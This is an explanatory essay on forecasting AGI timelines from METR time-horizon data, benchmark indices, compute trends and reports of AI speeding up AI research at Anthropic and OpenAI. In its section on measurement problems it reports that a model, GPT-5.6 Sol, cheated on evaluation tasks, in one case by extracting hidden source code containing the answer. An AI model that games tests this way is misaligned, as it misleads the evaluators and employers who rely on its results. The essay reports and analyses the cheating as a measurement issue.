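In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The first five rows of the table come from that update. In March METR corrected a calculation error, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
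| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 h | |

The estimated speed of this growth depends on the starting year. In METR's January update, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, it would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold or 17-fold in a year. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later gave doubling times of about four months, or 8-fold growth in a year.

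The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the original 170 tasks, METR had found a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. Most of the models were the same, so the new tasks probably account for much of the drop to 89 days. METR thinks the added tasks likely have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a further doubt about the early part of the trend. Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do the 2-minute tasks can therefore do many of the 30-minute ones, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

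This makes some of the progress after GPT-4 less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't explain the later growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon was already past the easy stretch, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours about thirteen months later. That is four doublings at a little over three months each, all in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are harder.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one new task,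 models designed tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Extending the trend to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, about 167 hours, as the target for their forecast. New employees often start to be useful after about that long, so a system that could do a month's work might also be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people on month-long tasks would surpass humans at founding companies, writing large programs and making scientific discoveries.

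Going from 16 hours to a month of work (167 hours) takes about 3.4 doublings, or log₂(167/16). At 80 per cent success, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours, so reaching a month takes about 5.4 doublings. The table counts from March 2026.

| Doubling time | A month at 50% success | A month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4 months (later readings) | May 2027 | January 2028 |
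| 196 days (trend since 2019) | January 2028 | February 2029 |

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach 50 per cent success on month-long tasks in mid-2029. They said that the faster growth since 2024 would bring that date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. If the faster trend continues, with task length doubling every four months, tasks that take a working year would follow about 14 months later, after another 3.6 doublings.

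None of these is yet a date for AGI. To use one that way, a forecaster has to assume that METR measured the starting point correctly and that growth will continue at the same rate. She also has to assume that software work is typical of other cognitive work, that tidy tasks are typical of ordinary jobs, that the chosen success rate is high enough, and that a system able to do a month's work could do a job that lasts for years.

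The starting point is doubtful. In its January update, METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable" with those tasks. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table should be one doubling time earlier.

Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Those figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. A working month lies inside that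 range, so Sol either had a one-month horizon already or was four doublings short. The lower figure is the better guide for an employer who wants the work done, but it could underestimate a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly.

METR has since looked for other ways to test the best models. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Five tasks can show a lot about a model but are too few to extend a trend line.

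It is harder to tell from the measurements whether the rate will hold. METR finds that an exponential fits its data better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so the data can't show whether a slowdown is near. Kwa and colleagues also note that AGI could have an infinite time horizon, because a person can work on a project of almost any length. An exponential never reaches infinity, so anyone who uses the trend to date AGI needs either faster-than-exponential growth later on or a finite time horizon, such as a month, as a stand-in.

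### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, while an accountant's client may not know what he wants or may change his mind. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether circumstances change during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This suggests that messiness delays a given horizon but doesn't prevent models from reaching it.

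METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including driving and using a computer, though at very different levels and with less reliable data. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon were a thousandth of software's, it would need ten doublings to reach software's current level, which would take a little over three years at four months each. Under a definition of AGI that requires every human cognitive ability, the arrival date depends on the slowest field.

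METR's task lengths also depend on the people it timed, who were skilled but new to the code they had to work on. In an experiment with real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI agents' results matched the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take one to three hours for someone who already maintains the code.

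In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave figures that allow a comparison of METR's trend with ordinary work. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks inside the company rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. One can estimate a time horizon for each month by placing its two rates at the geometric midpoints of these ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's curve through them.

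| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min |

This calculation is rough, because two points determine each curve and three of the four horizons lie outside the ranges OpenAI reported, with the 80 per cent horizons far outside. By this estimate, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon barely changed.

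Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion about reliability. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, he estimates the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores to METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His allowances raised OpenAI's figure, so the exact match with the table is partly luck. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong about both the present and the rate of growth.

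He is right about the present. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models available could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about 16 times the 50 per cent horizon in the table above. But METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as people who knew the software, so much of this gap may come from comparing models with two different groups of people. Also, if the gap stayed at 16-fold, models would reach a given horizon only four doublings later, or 16 months if each doubling takes four months.

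Naam's case about growth depends on the 80 per cent figures, which are fragile. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible as written, even a perfect agent succeeds only 85 per cent of the time, and small changes in the number of bad requests will move the 80 per cent horizon a lot. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. If the slow growth is real, it makes a large difference to forecasts. Projecting from October 2026, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success around the middle of 2029 if the doubling time stayed at five months. At 80 per cent success, they would not reach it until about 2040 at the growth rate in the table. Repeated measurements on tasks that people have checked are solvable would show whether the slow growth is real.

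Agents' success rates vary by kind of task even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A single time horizon averages over these differences. An employer could use an agent to monitor training runs long before the agent could replace a researcher.

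### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The highest score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate.

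Naam reports that, among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points on this index corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, or every four months. The match with METR's trend is reassuring because the index covers many more tests, but it isn't independent confirmation, since the five-point rule comes from METR's results and both measures favour work that a computer can mark.

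The index has risen steadily, which is evidence against the popular claims that progress stalled after GPT-5 and that it suddenly took off in 2026. But METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results for public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress, but argues that the unreleased models' results rule this out.

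Both findings can be true because Epoch AI tracks the best public score from any company, and Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company can double its own pace for a year without changing the pace of the field. If Anthropic keeps that pace now that it is at the front, the public index should rise faster once the unreleased models come out.

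### Computing power, money and algorithms

A trend line is more credible if the things that drive it will keep growing. Developers have been training AI models with more computing power and finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. They have also trained models to reason through problems and let them think for longer. In a 2025 essay, The case for AGI by 2030, Todd argues that all this can continue until roughly 2030 but becomes much harder after that.

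Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with fourfold growth in compute, that would be equivalent to having about 11 times as much compute each year, or about 16,000 times as much after four years.

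Physical compute can't grow at this rate for long. Epoch AI estimated that the power needed for the largest training runs was doubling every year. Nine doublings from one gigawatt would exceed the average electricity use of the United States, about 500 gigawatts. Power supply would limit growth much earlier, since power stations and grid connections take years to build. Chip production also limits growth. While AI uses a small share of the most advanced chip production, it can grow by taking capacity from phones and laptops, but once it uses most of that production, it can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories.

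In another study, from 2024, Epoch AI examined whether this growth could last until 2030 and concluded that a training run with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would probably be feasible by then, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. Money also becomes a limit. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and expected it to pass $1 billion by 2027. At the same rate, it would reach about $14 billion in 2030 and $1.1 trillion in 2035. Large companies could pay $14 billion if investors believed in the product, but probably no one would pay $1.1 trillion unless AI was already earning enormous sums.

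Todd concludes that AI will probably either become good enough by about 2030 to transform the economy or AI research, or begin to improve more slowly. A forecaster who agrees with him might give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and, if it hasn't arrived by then, only a 2 per cent chance in each later year. Her probability by the end of 2040 is 1 − 0.6 × 0.98¹⁰, or 51 per cent, so her median year is 2040.

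Forecasts based on compute are uncertain because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. Growth by a factor of 15,000 makes AGI by 2030 likely if the requirement is 1,000 times today's level, but unlikely if it is a billion times. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the requirement by comparing machine learning with the human brain and with evolution, and her estimates spanned many orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends are still informative because they follow from the economics of hardware. They report that the central estimates of compute-based forecasts now put AGI in the 2030s, but they want outsiders to test the models' assumptions much more rigorously.

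Progress could also slow before 2030. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to expect this is that some recent gains came from expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Until recently it used a tiny share of training compute, so developers could expand it greatly with relatively little additional compute, which they can't do again. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on a model's basic training and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total from 101 to 110, and raising it to 100 brings the total to 200. The next tenfold increase brings the total to 1,100.

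A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, uses this reasoning to predict that the growth of time horizons, which it put at about tenfold a year, will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It still takes the current rate as a sign that AGI is near, with a median estimate of three years. The public figures don't show a slowdown so far. The ECI rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, as fast as before, and METR's November update still found exponential growth in some capabilities. But the prediction runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

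Limits on compute would slow progress less if research became more productive. METR thought this had happened at Anthropic. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration there, and attributed most of it to AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. These claims are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training compute growing any faster. But they have very different implications for the years after 2030, when money and chips may be scarce. If spending drove the acceleration, it will fade as spending levels off, but if AI systems drove it, it could continue with the compute that developers already have.

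## AI systems doing AI research

AI research is cognitive work done on computers, so AI systems may learn to do it before most other jobs. If they did most of it, every improvement in AI would make them better at producing the next one, and decades of progress might happen in a few years. People in the field call this feedback recursive self-improvement (RSI), and the main argument for AGI arriving very soon depends on it.

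The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a current version of this argument, defended by Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research. He thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations in AI. A company with an AI system as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Interviews with AI researchers produced estimates that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast, and Davidson thinks capabilities could grow a thousandfold in one year.

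The term recursive self-improvement (RSI) causes confusion because people use it for different things. Some use it for any contribution AI makes to its own development, as METR (2026) notes, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that develops its successors without human help. RSI in the first sense already exists. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the more precise question of whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

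### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

The answer depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain for a model at the level of GPT-2 at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling about every nine months. Let R be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and let r be the number of doublings in A that one doubling of R yields:

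A = Rʳ

Suppose that AI systems now do all the research and that doubling A lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. The effort added each month is then proportional to A, so R grows at a rate proportional to Rʳ. Each doubling of A takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first took eight.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
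|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5.7 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | under 2 years |
| 1.2 | 8 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5 | 2 years 8 months |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 20 years 8 months |

When r is above 1, AI finds improvements faster than they become harder to find, and growth speeds up. With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 27 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. When r is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the work, so Good overstated the case when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

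In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, the acceleration would be hard to notice in the first year, but the range includes both an explosion and a rapid slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition that also covers the present, when people still do much of the research. Suppose that making software 1 per cent more efficient improves AI enough to raise research effort by c per cent. Progress then accelerates by itself if c is greater than 1/r. The table assumes that c is 1. If r is 1.2, c must exceed 0.83. While AI does only part of the work, c is lower than 1, but it could exceed 1 if better software made the AI researchers more intelligent as well as more numerous.

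### Limits from chips and from people

Even a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a month, and one in twenty leads to an improvement. If AI designs the experiments and writes the code instantly, the laboratory still gets 50 improvements a month. It gets 100 if the AI also chooses better experiments and raises the success rate to one in ten.

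To include this limit in the model, suppose that multiplying the number of AI researchers by n, with no extra chips, multiplies effective research effort by n^α. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises effective effort by only 41 per cent. Growth then speeds up only if α × r is above 1, so a loop with r at 1.2 would fade, because the product is 0.6.

A reasonable reply to this argument is that experiments need less computing power as software becomes more efficient. This applies best to small experiments, because some methods succeed on small models but fail on large ones, and testing them at full scale takes as many chips as before. The supply of chips can also grow. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites Epoch AI's finding that total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Progress can speed up for as long as that lasts,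 though it would then depend on chip factories as well as on AI.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's people and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that staff would find it harder to lose some of their team's computing power than the same share of its people.

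The human share of the work sets another limit. If AI takes over a share p of a project and does it s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80 per cent of the work and people still do the other 20 per cent, the speed-up is at most fivefold (1/0.2), even if AI does its share instantly. If AI does its share only ten times as fast as people, the speed-up is 3.6-fold. A 20-fold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 95 per cent of the work.

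A laboratory could try to get round this limit by replacing human judgment with trial and error. Instead of a senior researcher picking the best of fifty ideas, AI agents could test all fifty. But that takes far more experiments, so the laboratory would reach the limit on chips sooner.

With even a fivefold speed-up, a forecaster who thinks AGI needs 15 more years of progress at the 2025 pace would expect it three years after the speed-up began. The evidence so far concerns whether AI has sped up progress at all, by how much, and whether the speed-up causes further speed-ups.

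### A controlled trial with programmers

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known controlled trial of AI help with programming. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

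The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Part of the reason for the slowdown was that they spent time reading the code that the AI suggested and then rejected more than half of it.

The slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect in 2026, because the models were much weaker at the time of the trial and people who know a program thoroughly have less to gain from help. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

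METR thought the real gains were probably larger than it had measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants didn't submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. METR decided to redesign the experiment. A trial inside an AI company today would have the same problem.

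The developers' mistaken belief is the more lasting result, because much of what is known about AI companies comes from asking their staff. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because accurate answers to such questions are known to be hard to get.

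### What the companies count

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how that report set off the year's excitement about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's engineers were also each producing eight times as much code, although the company's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity.

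Claude's share of the code is also much larger than its share of the work. Suppose an engineer spends 30 per cent of her week typing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading results and talking to colleagues. If Claude did all the typing instantly, she would get through her work at most 1.4 times as fast.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, estimating that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. According to Zvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

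The published endpoints alone fit very different dates. A straight line from 1 per cent in February through 26 per cent in August reaches 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. An S-curve through the same two points passes 50 per cent in October 2026. The last few per cent may also be the hardest, and they matter a lot in the formula for the human share. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who predict late dates should revise their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's number doesn't quite measure this, because work that Claude leads still takes some human time.

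That September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that people had to step in more than half the time on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The term "intern" therefore suggests more reliability than OpenAI measured.

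OpenAI's staff rely on agents more each month. In October the median researcher's agent use came to about $2,400 a day at list prices, up from more than $600 in mid-August. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day, eleven times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These figures measure how much work OpenAI gives its agents, but they would also rise if the agents wasted more of their time.

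OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its newest models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

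Those accounts depend on memory, and people may take credit for what an agent suggested. Still, they are consistent with another OpenAI finding, that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. Some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred help from the latest internal model to help from a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. This comparison resembles OpenAI's 2025 standard for a "High" level of AI self-improvement, which requires a model to help each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career assistant would. A personal blog, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra at that level. A model at that level can be very useful without being able to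 run the research.

### METR inside Anthropic

The most informative measurement of results, rather than activity, comes from METR, an outside organization whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3.

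METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gave a factor of 1.9. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

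According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress sped up by a factor of 2 overall, AI alone would account for a factor of 1.8, and if it sped up by 1.4, about 1.3.

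The staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate for some tasks, the work as a whole could be going only about twice as fast. That would happen if AI made 55 per cent of the necessary work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest.

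Anthropic had reached a more cautious conclusion in August. In its public risk report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's best estimate was slightly under 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspected this was an overestimate but admitted that the true factor might exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, but with a range from 1.3 to 3, the factor could have been above or below 2. METR's later estimate also included newer models, so the two findings hardly conflict.

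Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating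 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than Anthropic's own word because METR took no payment and chose its own conclusions. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's results show a much smaller acceleration. On its internal version of the same index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. That is 17 per cent faster, during a year when OpenAI's use of agents multiplied. The two figures cover different models and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic's doubling may not apply to the whole industry.

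*Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Claude Mythos Preview, gives two other possible reasons for Anthropic's jump. The training run may have been larger than usual, or the models may have been tuned to the company's internal benchmarks. METR saw the internal data and rejected the first explanation, but tuning is harder to rule out from a redacted report.

### Research projects without a human lead

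Agents could speed up the work at these companies while people chose the direction. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a whole project without that guidance. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers were not online or in the training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

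Human reviewers rejected both agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had read the literature, set up their computers, run hundreds of experiments and written up the results without help. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day, based on poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed course. AI review tools pointed out many of the faults the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings, and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. Neither agent spent half its budget, and one declared the project finished seven hours early.

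Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also had no human comparison, and a good doctoral student given six days might not have produced an acceptable paper either. Stronger models have come out since. But the deadline probably doesn't explain why the agents failed to abandon bad ideas, because they stopped with time and money left. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

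METR tested a narrower kind of research, in which anyone can measure success. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, most of it on ideas that failed. It gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000, which at that rate would have paid people for an improvement of about 4 per cent. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

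*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the low branches. On an untouched tree, the robot fills baskets in minutes, and its owner may conclude that it works far faster than a person, but it finds almost nothing on a tree that people have already picked. An agent's early successes on a new problem therefore can't show how fast research would go if agents did all of it. More capable agents would change this result, and each new model is somewhat more capable.

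### How strong the loop is now

AI's acceleration of AI research can sustain itself only if each gain in capability raises research productivity by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If AI doubled a laboratory's pace of research once and then helped no further, progress would continue at the new pace without speeding up again.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that, for the feedback to be strong enough, each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents came out, and concluded that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be strengthening. If the index rises by 15 points in a year, gains of 9 per cent a point compound to make research about 3.6 times as productive, compared with the 8 times required.

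The 9 per cent figure is based on engineers' reports of their own speed, which METR's trial gives good reason to distrust. If engineers exaggerate, the loop is further from sustaining itself than the estimate suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so an average since the launch of coding agents may understate the current return. They call the calibration a first draft and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

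In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. On the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, about 1.7 times would be enough. At the rate models have improved, reaching the lower threshold could take a year or two, while reaching Naam's could take many years. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Zvi gives the example of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

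Better data could narrow this gap. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no leading laboratory systematically reports this information, and that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

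Several people who lead this research expect that to change soon. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 (Exame, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, 2026). These extrapolations have the same weakness as the trend lines for shorter tasks, because long projects include decisions about what to abandon, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' work made such decisions badly. The same month, Pachocki also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

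OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki and Sam Altman said in 2025 that they would "define what that means" when the time came, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Without a definition, OpenAI could announce success with a system that runs most experiments while people still choose them. The formula for the human share gives very different results for that system and for one that works without people.

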